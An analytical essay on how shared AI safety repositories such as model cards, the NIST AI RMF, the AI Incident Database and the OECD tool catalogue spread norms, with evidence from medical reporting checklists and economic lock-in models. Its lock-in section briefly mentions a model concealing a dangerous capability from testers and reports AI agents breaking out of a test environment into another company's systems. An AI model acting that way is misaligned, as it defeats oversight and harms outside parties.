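# How shared catalogues of AI safety practice spread norms and make them hard to change

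## What the repositories are and what is disputed

A model card is a short structured document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses, training, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the format when developers had no standard way to report how well a trained model performs, or for whom. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and any documents that came with such systems gave buyers little warning. Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts models for download, later made the card a default file. According to its *Hub documentation*, the site displays a model's README, the text file that customarily introduces a software project, as the model card, and the company supplies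 a template. *Recital 89* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation, encourages developers of free and open-source AI components, other than general-purpose models, to follow "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". Recitals explain a statute and are not binding, but the Act imposes binding documentation duties elsewhere. *TechOps* (2025) describes two card formats that other researchers designed with those duties in mind, Use Case Cards and AI Cards, and offers more detailed templates of its own.

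The model card template is an example of a best-practice repository, a maintained public collection of practices, tools, templates or cases that others are meant to reuse. "Catalogue" here means a repository that lists tools. Repositories are appealing because a small company with no safety staff can copy what a larger one worked out. People disagree about whether this copying improves the worst performers, makes early methods hard to replace, or mostly produces paperwork. The effect depends largely on what a repository contains and who maintains it, and the four main kinds differ considerably in both.

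### Four kinds of repository

The model card is a template, a set of headings with prompts under them. The original has nine sections. Four of them give basic details of the model, its intended use, the relevant "factors" and the metrics the developer chose. Two more describe the data used for training and for evaluation, and another, called "quantitative analyses", reports the test results. The last two deal with ethical considerations and with any remaining caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might change performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera, or the lighting. The quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups, since a system can work well on average for women and for older people but still fail older women. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles and one for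 a model that detects toxic comments. They meant each card to run to one or two pages and to serve readers from engineers choosing a model to people whom its errors might harm. Developers could adapt the sections, and could give a minimal account of the training data where they could not describe it in full.

Hugging Face maintains a working version of the template, though nobody maintains the 2018 paper itself. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) provided an updated template, an annotated copy and a tool for writing cards without programming. In a course chapter on model cards, Hugging Face tells developers that they can publish a model without a card or leave sections out. *MetaGAI* (2026) notes in passing that many leave out evaluation and limitations.

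A process framework describes how an organisation should manage risk, whatever model it builds or buys. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). In a 2020 act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, to write it. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after several drafts and workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. OODA Loop's *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* quotes the agency's count of about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework is voluntary and intended for organisations of any size in any sector.

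NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles, training and culture across the whole organisation.
- Map establishes what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. At the end of it the organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found, up to and including switching the system off.

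The functions break down into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories: 19 under govern, 18 under map, 22 under measure and 13 under manage. Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. Under Measure 2.11, for instance, the organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but no metric or threshold is specified. One firm could run a demanding test and another a trivial one, and both could report that they had met the subcategory.

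A companion website, the Playbook, supplies some of what the core leaves out. Its entries follow the core's subcategories, and a full entry has an explanation, suggested actions, advice on transparency and documentation, and references. NIST says that the Playbook is not a checklist and that organisations may take as many or as few suggestions as they like. Anyone may also reuse parts of it in their own internal guidance, so its wording can spread to documents that don't mention the Playbook.

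The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. A self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody counts as near harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it was modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme in cybersecurity, which gives each known software flaw a single identifier so that everyone can refer to the same thing. Each entry in the database likewise has a number and a title, and is based on one or more published reports. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports.

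Editors have to decide where one incident stops and the next begins, which can be hard. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Nobody can say exactly when the harm started or whether it ended, and an editor could reasonably record one incident or thousands. Some entries also include a structured classification of the harm or its causes. Paeth and colleagues regard these classifications as what makes a collection useful for preventing repeats, yet when they wrote, only 188 incidents, about a quarter, had a classification of the technical failure. The AI Incident Database lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers and researchers among its users. The hope is that someone planning a product will look up what went wrong with similar ones.

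The fourth kind is the tool catalogue. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* for practitioners and policymakers. It uses "tool" broadly, to cover technical tools such as software that looks for bias or security holes, procedural tools such as guidelines and risk management frameworks, and educational tools such as training programmes. Recent listings range from a vulnerability scanner for language models to a handbook on the use of high-risk AI in border control and policing. Each entry has a one-paragraph description, labels such as country of origin, type of tool and stage of the AI lifecycle, and a space for "use cases", where people who have tried the tool can report how it went. The entry for the NIST Playbook repeats NIST's own description almost word for word and has no use cases.

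### What curation covers

Curation means deciding what enters a repository, how to describe each entry, and when to revise or remove it. Distinguishing these decisions is useful because an organisation can take care over one and neglect another.

| Repository | Admitting | Describing | Revising or removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card template | Mitchell and colleagues chose the nine sections | The template gives prompts; each developer writes its own card | Hugging Face published an updated template in 2022; developers update their own cards, or don't |
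| NIST AI RMF and Playbook | NIST chose the content after public comment | NIST writes the outcomes and the suggested actions | NIST is revising version 1.0; the Playbook waits for the result |
| AI Incident Database | Editors decide which submissions count as incidents | Editors link reports to incidents; outside groups add classifications | Editors add new reports to existing incidents |
| OECD catalogue | Anyone can submit a tool, and software adds popular ones from the code-sharing site GitHub | Submitters supply descriptions; for the GitHub tools ChatGPT assigns labels, which the OECD says it reviews | The OECD removes an entry that goes two years without an update |

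The gap between intention and practice is widest in revision. NIST calls the framework a living document and promises to update the Playbook about twice a year, but the *Playbook Audit Log* ends in August 2023, with search tags, formatting changes and a PDF version. The suggested actions last changed in March 2023, before most organisations had much experience with generative AI. NIST has added material alongside the core, notably a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for critical infrastructure in April 2026, but so far it has extended the framework without rewriting it. A rewrite is now under way, and the reasons for it are partly political. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records in a later notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion,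 and to climate change.

The OECD removes a tool from its catalogue when the entry becomes outdated, but a poor tool can stay indefinitely if its owner keeps the entry up to date. The AI Incident Database has less need to remove entries, since a report of a past accident does not go out of date the way a testing method does. Its weak point is probably its reliance on one editor, Daniel Atherton. It credits him with 902 new incidents, while all anonymous contributors together come second with 156. His judgement about what counts as an incident therefore shapes a large part of the record.

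### How an entry spreads

None of these four bodies can order anyone to copy an entry. Entries spread through other people's decisions, by at least six channels.

- Default templates. A developer who writes any README for a model on Hugging Face has, as far as the site's display goes, produced a model card.
- Cross-references between frameworks. The US telecommunications agency NTIA drew on the NIST AI RMF in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), when it argued that developers should release more information about training data, models and adverse incidents.
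- Procurement forms. ThinkTech's *Model Card Template* addresses organisations that are deploying or buying a model and need a structured way to record where it fails.
- Training courses. Code.org and Kaggle, two websites that teach programming and data science, both have lessons on model cards, which *What's documented in AI?* (2024) includes in a list of resources.
- Auditors' checklists. The US banking regulator OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with headings for testing, documentation and independent challenge, and a bank that expects an examination has good reason to organise its own files under the same headings. (The regulator writes "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with a September 2026 executive order on federal terminology that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)
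- Citation in law. The AI Act's encouragement of model cards is a mild case. Some US state laws name the NIST AI RMF, and a law can go as far as a safe harbour, a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework.

Some of these channels are easier to reverse than others. Hugging Face can change its template in an afternoon, but a legislature that has named a framework in a statute may need years to name another. Teachers, buyers and auditors each have to notice the change before they pass it on.

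### Three views, and what would count for each

The practice floor is the weakest safety practice still found, or still accepted, among the organisations concerned. Lock-in occurs when a method stays in use because others use it, even though a better one is available. Decoupling means adopting a practice on paper while the work it should govern, or the result it should produce, does not change.

One view is that shared repositories raise the minimum standard of practice, because copying takes so little effort that even organisations that would otherwise do nothing can manage it. Another is that they cause lock-in, because whatever method was available when someone compiled the repository becomes the one that courses teach, buyers request and laws cite. A third is that they usually lead to decoupling, in which organisations adopt the headings and vocabulary but build and release systems as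 before. The first two effects could occur together, because a mediocre test can improve practice at a firm that tested nothing and hold back a firm that would have done better. Decoupling is harder to reconcile with a higher minimum standard, unless only the documentation has improved.

Showing that the floor rose requires looking at the organisations with the weakest documentation. If the best companies write longer model cards while a third of the field still writes none, the average improves but the floor stays where it was. Customers and regulators were also pressing for documentation over the same years, so if the template made a difference, the improvement should follow its arrival and be larger among organisations that encountered it than among similar ones that didn't. For frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, the documents to compare are system cards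 (the longer safety reports they publish with a model or product) and frontier safety frameworks (their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them). The comparison should test whether the weakest of these documents, and the testing behind them, got better or worse once rivals had something to copy.

"Found" and "accepted" practice can also differ. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft that the agency hopes to turn into an international standard, requires a model's documentation to identify the model. Its base template makes intended use, training and evaluation optional, though a default profile in an annex calls for more. A document could therefore conform to the base template and contain no test results. If buyers came to treat conformity as sufficient, the accepted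 minimum would be lower than what many developers already do.

Lock-in is hard to prove because a method may last for other reasons. It may be good, or nobody may have found a better one, and either could explain the long period without entries in the Playbook's log. Showing lock-in requires evidence that a better alternative was available and practical to adopt, and that users kept the old method because others did. A plausible candidate is the four-fifths rule, a US employment screening test that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The case for lock-in would be stronger if catalogues kept listing tools without validation, meaning evidence from an experiment, a pilot or real use that a tool is usable and works as claimed. Prompt replacement of a discredited method would weaken the case. Templates are meant to get people to use the same format, which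 is also how lock-in happens. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to become standard so that users could compare models, and a developer who moves to a better format loses some of that comparability until others move too.

Decoupling would be supported by evidence that developers published more cards and policies and cited the NIST AI RMF more often, but did not change which tests they ran or which releases they delayed, and that the same accidents recurred. Cases where filling in the document changed the product would be evidence against it. Amironesei and Dunietz describe one way this could happen. Writing documentation forces an organisation to gather facts about data, design and testing that are scattered among its teams, and people who have those facts in front of them may decide differently. Outsiders can rarely observe this process, so decoupling is the hardest of the three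 claims to test, and records of actual harm are more valuable than their patchy coverage would suggest.

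## The case that shared catalogues raise the minimum standard

People who run repositories tend to start from the same complaint, that good practices exist but the organisations that need them don't know about them. According to the OECD, practitioners have many tools for making AI trustworthy but struggle to find them, and struggle even more to work out which are the most effective. It wants its catalogue to let anyone compare tools and build on other people's work.

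NIST makes a similar case for its framework. Organisations can apply it "in varying degrees and capacities", so a bank and a two-person start-up can each adopt as much of it as they can manage. NIST expects to revise it as the technology changes and users give feedback. Mitchell and colleagues emphasised comparing models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance figures.

All three assume that weak practice often comes from ignorance or lack of time. If that's right, giving people something to copy should help, especially those whose practice is weakest.

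### Four ways copying could help

A company of ten people that sells software for sorting job applications might employ nobody to work on safety. Someone there still has to learn that companies test such software for bias, find a method, judge whether it's any good and fit it to the product. A catalogue makes the first two steps easier. A large developer has staff who would have done all this anyway, so the catalogue helps the small company more. It helps less with judging the method. The OECD says that its secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but adds in a disclaimer on the same page that it neither vets nor endorses the tools.

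A common vocabulary helps the people who deal with developers. Suppose a hospital asks five suppliers how well their models work, and each supplier picks its own measure and test population. The hospital can't rank them, and a supplier with poor results for older patients can choose a measure that hides the problem. If all five use the same headings, a buyer with little expertise can ask each of them the same questions, and an auditor can ask them again next year. Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to show policymakers and regulators what to ask. They also thought developers would have a reason to answer, since users could then tell which model suited their purpose. Khullar, in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, notes that some formal standards also exist mainly to settle terminology.

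Agreed headings also make omissions visible. If most model cards have a section for results by group, a customer or a journalist can notice an empty one and ask why. Without agreed headings, few readers will notice that a developer gives no results for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues point to older fields where separate results for women mattered. Crash testers began to use dummies modelled on women only after research showed that serious head injuries in side impacts were more common among women than among men. Drugs tested only on men led to overdosing in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender. Agreed headings expose omissions only if most developers fill in the section, because an empty one won't stand out if three quarters of them are empty.

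Finally, a repository gives lawmakers and courts a ready description of what a careful developer does, which few of them could write from scratch. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) illustrates how close repository text and legal text can be. It builds on model cards and similar cards for datasets, and relates them to duties in the then draft AI Act, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations. Khullar describes another route, in which European standards bodies write standards at the European Commission's request, and organisations follow them as the main way of complying with the Act. Once a text has legal force, or a court uses it to decide who is liable, it also affects organisations that have never opened a catalogue.

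The mechanisms affect different organisations. Making practices easier to find helps an organisation that wants to do better but doesn't know how. It has no effect on one that would prefer not to run a test, so for unwilling organisations the case depends on buyers, critics and the law.

### Raising the floor and raising the average

Suppose ten developers have safety practices at levels 1 to 10, one at each level, so the mean is 5.5. A shared catalogue then sets level 4 as the minimum buyers will accept.

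| Stage | Levels of the ten developers | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Buyers insist on 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 6.1 |
| The top three relax to 7 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

The three weakest developers gain 3, 2 and 1 levels, which raises the mean to 6.1. The three strongest may then notice that customers no longer reward anything above level 7. If they drop to level 7, they lose 1, 2 and 3 levels, and the mean returns to 5.5, although the minimum is still 4.

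The change clearly benefits the public if careless small firms cause most of the harm. But it could leave the public worse off if the greatest danger comes from a few very capable systems and the developers at levels 8 to 10 build them.

The minimum standard can also rise without any developer improving. If the three weakest developers go out of business, the lowest level among the other seven is 4 and their mean is 7. Someone who compares only each year's average or only each year's minimum would count this as a success. A researcher therefore has to follow the same developers over time and check that the weak ones improved, as well as show that the catalogue caused the change. Anyone who claims that safety improved overall also has to check that the strong ones didn't get worse.

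### The precedent in medical journals

The best-measured precedent is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what researchers should include when they report a randomised clinical trial. Researchers, statisticians and journal editors created it in 1996 because published reports often left out what readers needed to judge a trial. It fits the definition of a best-practice repository, and its maintainers have kept it up to date. For the latest version, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, surveyed more than 300 people, added seven items, deleted one and told users to abandon the 2010 version. This supports NIST's hope that a shared text can adapt.

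*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. One of the main comparisons was between trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT and trials in journals that didn't, on 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four sub-items on blinding (who knew which treatment each patient received) and a total score.

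Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, a strict threshold the team chose because many of the evaluations were of doubtful quality. The largest was for allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately. They were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers produced the random sequence and how they chose the number of patients. The other two significant differences were in the total score and in the explanation of why the trial was needed. The difference in explaining the need for the trial was small, and it lost significance when the team excluded evaluations that didn't strictly fit its definition of endorsement.

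This is decent evidence, but it doesn't establish that CONSORT caused the difference. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse a checklist may already have stricter editors. Many of the outcomes also come from the same trial reports, so 25 results in one direction are weaker evidence than 25 independent studies would be. Three of the five reviewers lead the CONSORT group and a fourth works for it, as they disclose. Hopewell and colleagues, who include two of those leaders, accept that the comparison can't prove a causal effect. However, Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, so serious enforcement might have had a larger effect.

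The result also comes closer than an average score would to showing a change in the minimum standard, because most of the outcomes measure how many reports fall below a line. Many still do. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* (Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues, 2020) looked at 989 trials that Cochrane reviewers had assessed. For 66% of the trials published up to 1995, the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was a risk of bias from poor allocation concealment. For those published from 2010 onwards, the figure was 55%. A smaller share of reports fell short in the later group, but the weakest practice found there was much the same.

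There is less evidence for other checklists. In *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement* (2014), Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed 101 reporting guidelines other than CONSORT. Researchers had studied the relation between journal endorsement and complete reporting for only nine of them, and the team could analyse data for seven. Almost none of the differences on individual items were statistically significant. The samples were small, so the results are weak evidence either way, but they do mean that CONSORT's record is unusual and can't be assumed to hold for checklists in general.

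Several later experiments tested ways of getting people to follow a checklist. The most relevant to the difficulty of finding the right checklist is a trial by Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*. Their centre in Oxford had already built a website that directs researchers to the right checklist for their study. In a pilot with 20 manuscripts, only five authors added anything to their methods section after completing the checklist, so the team tried helping earlier. It gave half the participants an article template with the checklist items written into it. For the other half, it recommended the right checklist and gave some general advice.

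Of 130 participants, only 37 returned a manuscript. Those with the template reported 57% of the items completely and those without it 50%. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points worse to 18 points better, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. The 50% may be more informative, because participants without the template had been given the right checklist and knew that experts would check their manuscripts against it. They still left half the items missing or incomplete, so finding the checklist was evidently not their main problem.

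Reminding peer reviewers to check didn't help much either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important reporting items. In the first, on reports of trial results, authors reported 69% of the items adequately when reviewers had received the email and 67% when they hadn't. In the second, on trial protocols, both figures were about 46%.

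Having an expert do the checking did work. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items in each manuscript and wrote to its authors with specific requests. Each check took 87 minutes on average. The revised manuscripts reported an average of 7.0 items adequately, compared with 5.7 after ordinary peer review. The experiment involved one expert, one journal and 24 manuscripts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

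Doug Altman, a statistician who helped lead CONSORT, anticipated this in a 2012 talk, saying that "endorsement without enforcement is useless", according to *A multiyear systematic survey of the quality of reporting for randomised trials*. That may be too strong, given the differences that Turner and colleagues found, but stricter written rules don't reliably help either. In *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026) graded the rules of 20 journals and found no significant link between their strictness and how often articles named a suitable guideline. The comparison is flawed, though, because the team read the rules in October 2025, but the articles from three of the four specialties date from 2019, when some of the rules may have been different.

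For AI, this suggests that the search-cost argument is weaker than it looks and that more depends on whether somebody reads the document and asks about the gaps. Medical journals can refuse to publish an incomplete report, but Hugging Face lets developers publish a model with no card, so a demanding buyer or auditor would have to do the editor's job.

### Whether fuller reports mean better work

One objection is that all this concerns only reporting. A researcher can fully describe a badly designed trial, and a developer can fill in every section of a model card for a model that nobody should use. Cisneros-Barrios and colleagues stress that complete reporting isn't the same as sound method, and suspect that many authors see the checklists as an administrative chore.

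Altman published an article called "The scandal of poor medical research" in 1994, and *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022) recalls him saying that his only regret was writing "poor" instead of "bad". He and other supporters of reporting standards argue that nobody can challenge an omission until it is visible. Hopewell and colleagues quote his line that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". In one example from Blanco and colleagues, an expert asked researchers who had called their trial "double-blind" to say exactly who was blinded. Researchers who have blinded the patients but not the people assessing the results must then admit it or lie, and if they admit it, an editor can decide whether the trial is good enough.

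It is harder to establish whether conduct then improves. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) used software to estimate the risk of bias in trials over several decades. Between the early 1990s and 2010–2018, the risk from poor random sequence generation fell from 54% to 36%, and the risk from poor allocation concealment fell from 63% to 51%. Over the same period, the share of reports that mentioned CONSORT rose from 1% to 20%. The falls in risk may reflect better reporting as well as better conduct, since the software put "high" and "unclear" risk in the same category and a better description alone could move a trial to "low".

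Figures from Rademaker and colleagues suggest that better reporting could explain much of the change. In their sample, over roughly the same years, "unclear" ratings alone fell by 27 percentage points for random sequence generation and by 11 for allocation concealment. These falls are at least about as large as those Vinkers and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different trials and judged them differently, but it leaves little firm evidence that researchers ran their trials better. Rademaker and colleagues also note that many trials had used blinding even though their reports gave no information about it. Similarly, some AI developers who start to report a test may have been running it all along, so their documents would improve without any change in their practice.

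## The case that catalogues lock in early, weak methods

People who worry about lock-in doubt that AI safety methods will usually be replaced in an orderly way, as the CONSORT checklist was in 2025. Most of the theory behind this doubt comes from economists who studied typewriters, railways and video recorders, and its best-known version is W. Brian Arthur's model.

### How early choices can decide the outcome

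*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. In one example, reproduced in Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, method A is worth 10 + 0.1n to someone who adopts it after n others have. Method B is worth 4 + 0.3n, so it starts lower but gains more from each adoption.

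| Earlier adopters of the same method | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. For the second, A is worth 10.1 and B is still worth 4 because it has no users. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20 and B is still worth 4, so nobody chooses B and its higher values are never reached. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been worth as much after 30 adoptions as A is after 30, and after 100 it would have been worth 34 rather than 20.

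If each adopter keeps the value available on the day it chose, the first hundred adopters get 1,495 in total from A, which is 390 less than they would have got from B. But the first 30 would have done worse with B, and none of them has a reason to accept less for the sake of strangers.

Nothing in this example is random, so A would win every time. Chance matters in another of Arthur's examples, where adopters have different tastes. Half of them initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each method's value rises by 0.1 with each user. Someone who prefers B will still choose A once A is more than 20 users ahead. Until one method gets that far ahead, the lead drifts up and down with the order in which people happen to arrive, like a running count of coin tosses. After that, everyone picks the leader and the lead only grows. Each method has an even chance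 at the start, and a few early arrivals can tip the result.

### Adding a curator

Arthur's model has no catalogue. Suppose someone publishes one that lists A, and the listing is worth 1 point to any adopter because customers recognise the method. In the coin-toss example, people who prefer B now switch to A once it is more than 10 users ahead, while people who prefer A switch to B only once it is more than 30 ahead. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%. A listing worth 2 points, which exactly offsets the preference of people who favour B, raises it to 98%. A curator who lists A because it was the only candidate available can therefore decide which method wins without comparing the two.

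A listing also protects a method that has already become dominant. In the first example, 100 organisations use A, which is worth 20 to the next organisation, including what A has gained from its users. A new method, C, worth 22 to its first user, would therefore be adopted. But if a listing adds 5 points to A, A is worth 25 and C fails. A method worth 40 would still succeed. The listing shuts out methods that are only moderately better, and most progress in testing may well be of that kind.

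Choosing the test listed in a catalogue can benefit a company without benefiting the public. The company may find it easier to satisfy a customer's lawyers, but being listed doesn't make the test detect more faults.

A curator can also push the other way, but how much support this takes depends heavily on timing. Before anyone has chosen, a listing worth 7 points makes B worth 11 to the first adopter, and after 21 adoptions B can attract newcomers without it. Once 100 organisations use A, the same listing still makes B worth 11, but A is worth 20. The curator would then need a listing worth more than 16 points, and would have to continue some support for 54 newcomers in a row before B could attract the next one unaided. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model, similarly advised governments to tilt the process towards a favoured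 technology at the outset, because small subsidies to the loser do nothing later. He added that the eventual returns to a technology may be hard to know.

Switching everyone at once avoids a gradual build-up of users. If all 100 users of A switch to B together, and each benefits from the others' presence, the value to each rises from 20 to 34. The switch is worthwhile if retraining and new software cost each user less than 14. The value to anyone who switched alone would drop from 20 to 4, so a joint switch needs a curator, a regulator or an agreement.

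### What the results depend on

The harm comes from B gaining more value per user than A, not from rising value alone. If both methods gained 0.1 per user, A would still take the whole field, but it would always be 6 points better, so nobody would lose anything. Anyone who applies the model to a real method therefore has to show that the neglected rival would have improved faster with use, or was better to begin with.

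Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), focused on what adopters know. In many real cases, an early adopter also benefits when others join later, as the first owner of a telephone did. If adopters can see the whole table and expect there to be more than 30 of them eventually, they can all choose B from the start. Each needs only to expect the others to do the same. But people who expect A to win will choose A for that reason, and Arthur's 1989 article concludes that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

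Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that Arthur's technologies have no owners. An owner of B could pay the first 21 adopters about 63 points in total to choose it, and recover the money from later ones. This solution looks limited for AI safety because many methods are free to copy, so nobody who subsidised the early users of a better bias test could be sure of earning the money back. However, a catalogue's curator can do some of the coordinating that an owner would do in a market.

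Arthur also assumes that adopters can't wait, because their old equipment wears out, and can't switch after choosing. If they could wait, each would prefer to let others go first. A release date or a customer's deadline likewise prevents an AI developer from waiting. The result in which a curator moves everyone to B requires instead that existing users can switch, that the curator knows B is better, and that users will follow the curator.

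### What earlier users are worth in AI safety

The model applies only if a safety method becomes more valuable as more people use it, which could happen for several reasons.

- Trained staff. A company that adopts a common test can hire people who have run it before, and training courses teach what employers ask for.
- Existing software. Once a vendor's product calculates the four-fifths rule, its customers get that test for almost nothing and would have to build any other themselves.
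- Auditors' templates. An auditor who checks fifty clients under one set of headings will need more time for a client that uses another.
- Comparability with past reports. A developer that changes its test can't show whether this year's model is safer than last year's, unless it runs the old test as well.
- Legal comfort. After an accident, it is easier to defend a method that everyone else used than an unfamiliar one that may have been better, and easier still if a statute names it.

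Arthur was writing about technologies that improve with use. He noted that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once designs had spent time in the air. The five advantages listed make a safety method more convenient, but they don't make it better at finding faults. That would require users to report failures and somebody to revise the method, so a popular test that nobody revises could gain all five advantages and stay as weak as it was.

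In one respect AI safety seems less prone to lock-in than typing or railways, because a developer can run two tests on the same model, while few people will learn two keyboards. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes criteria for retiring flawed benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), points out that developers of frontier models no longer need to train a model specially for each benchmark, so they can immediately run a replacement on older models. This makes old and new models comparable again with modest effort. It doesn't address auditors' habits or the legal comfort of using established methods, which may be stronger causes of lock-in.

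### Why early methods are likely to be weak

Locking in early methods does little damage if they are good. Older industries often improved their methods after accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts those industries with frontier AI, where some harms could be irreversible or global and would leave no chance to learn. Capabilities may also improve before adequate safeguards exist, and a model might conceal a dangerous capability from its testers. A test designed for models that don't hide anything could then make such a model look safe.

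Curators also have little evidence about which practices work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks uncertain. Most of these frameworks are recent, developers publish little about how they apply them, and no standardised external audit exists. A curator who collects them today has to judge them by how sensible they look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that existing risk management standards and AI safety practices are not enough by themselves for frontier AI.

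Guidance goes out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. None of the nine sections of the 2018 model card is specifically for this kind of failure. A developer could describe it under "caveats and recommendations", but the format doesn't prompt anyone to check for it.

The harm from lock-in depends on how specific the catalogue's entries are. Advice to write down a system's intended use probably ages slowly, but a specific test, with a threshold and a list of questions, can become obsolete when the next model is released. The NIST framework's core mostly avoids this problem by not prescribing tests, but that also gives a weak organisation less to copy.

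### The dispute over QWERTY

All this shows that lock-in to an inferior option is possible, but Arthur said in 1983 that someone still had to show how far it applied to the actual economy. Economists have argued about that ever since, mostly using the example of the QWERTY keyboard layout.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY keyboard layout to the early 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop a typewriter's type bars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rival machines without type bars soon removed the reason for the layout, and some had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing a machine's keys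 was becoming cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered QWERTY too.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system, QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and the ergonomic studies in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

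Puffert partly agrees with each side. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that David had relied on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10%. Both figures are far below the 20 to 40% in an Apple advertisement that David quoted, and switching would probably not repay the cost. However, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won through independent typing teachers. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any did so in the years that mattered.

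"Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History", by Liebowitz and Margolis, separates three claims. The first is that history determined which method people use, which may do no harm. The second is that the method turned out worse than an alternative, although nobody could have known this at the time. The third is that people could have known, and would have gained overall by switching, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a market failure, and doubt that anyone has found a real example.

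The best candidate in Puffert's survey is Britain's small coal wagons. A later study found that few coal users benefited from them, although one historian had defended them as suited to small deliveries. The study estimated that larger wagons, owned and run by the railways, would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the mines and railways after the Second World War. Until then, collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until most wagons had changed. Under a single owner, the wagons were replaced quickly. This resembles the result in which a curator moves everyone at once, though it required a change of ownership.

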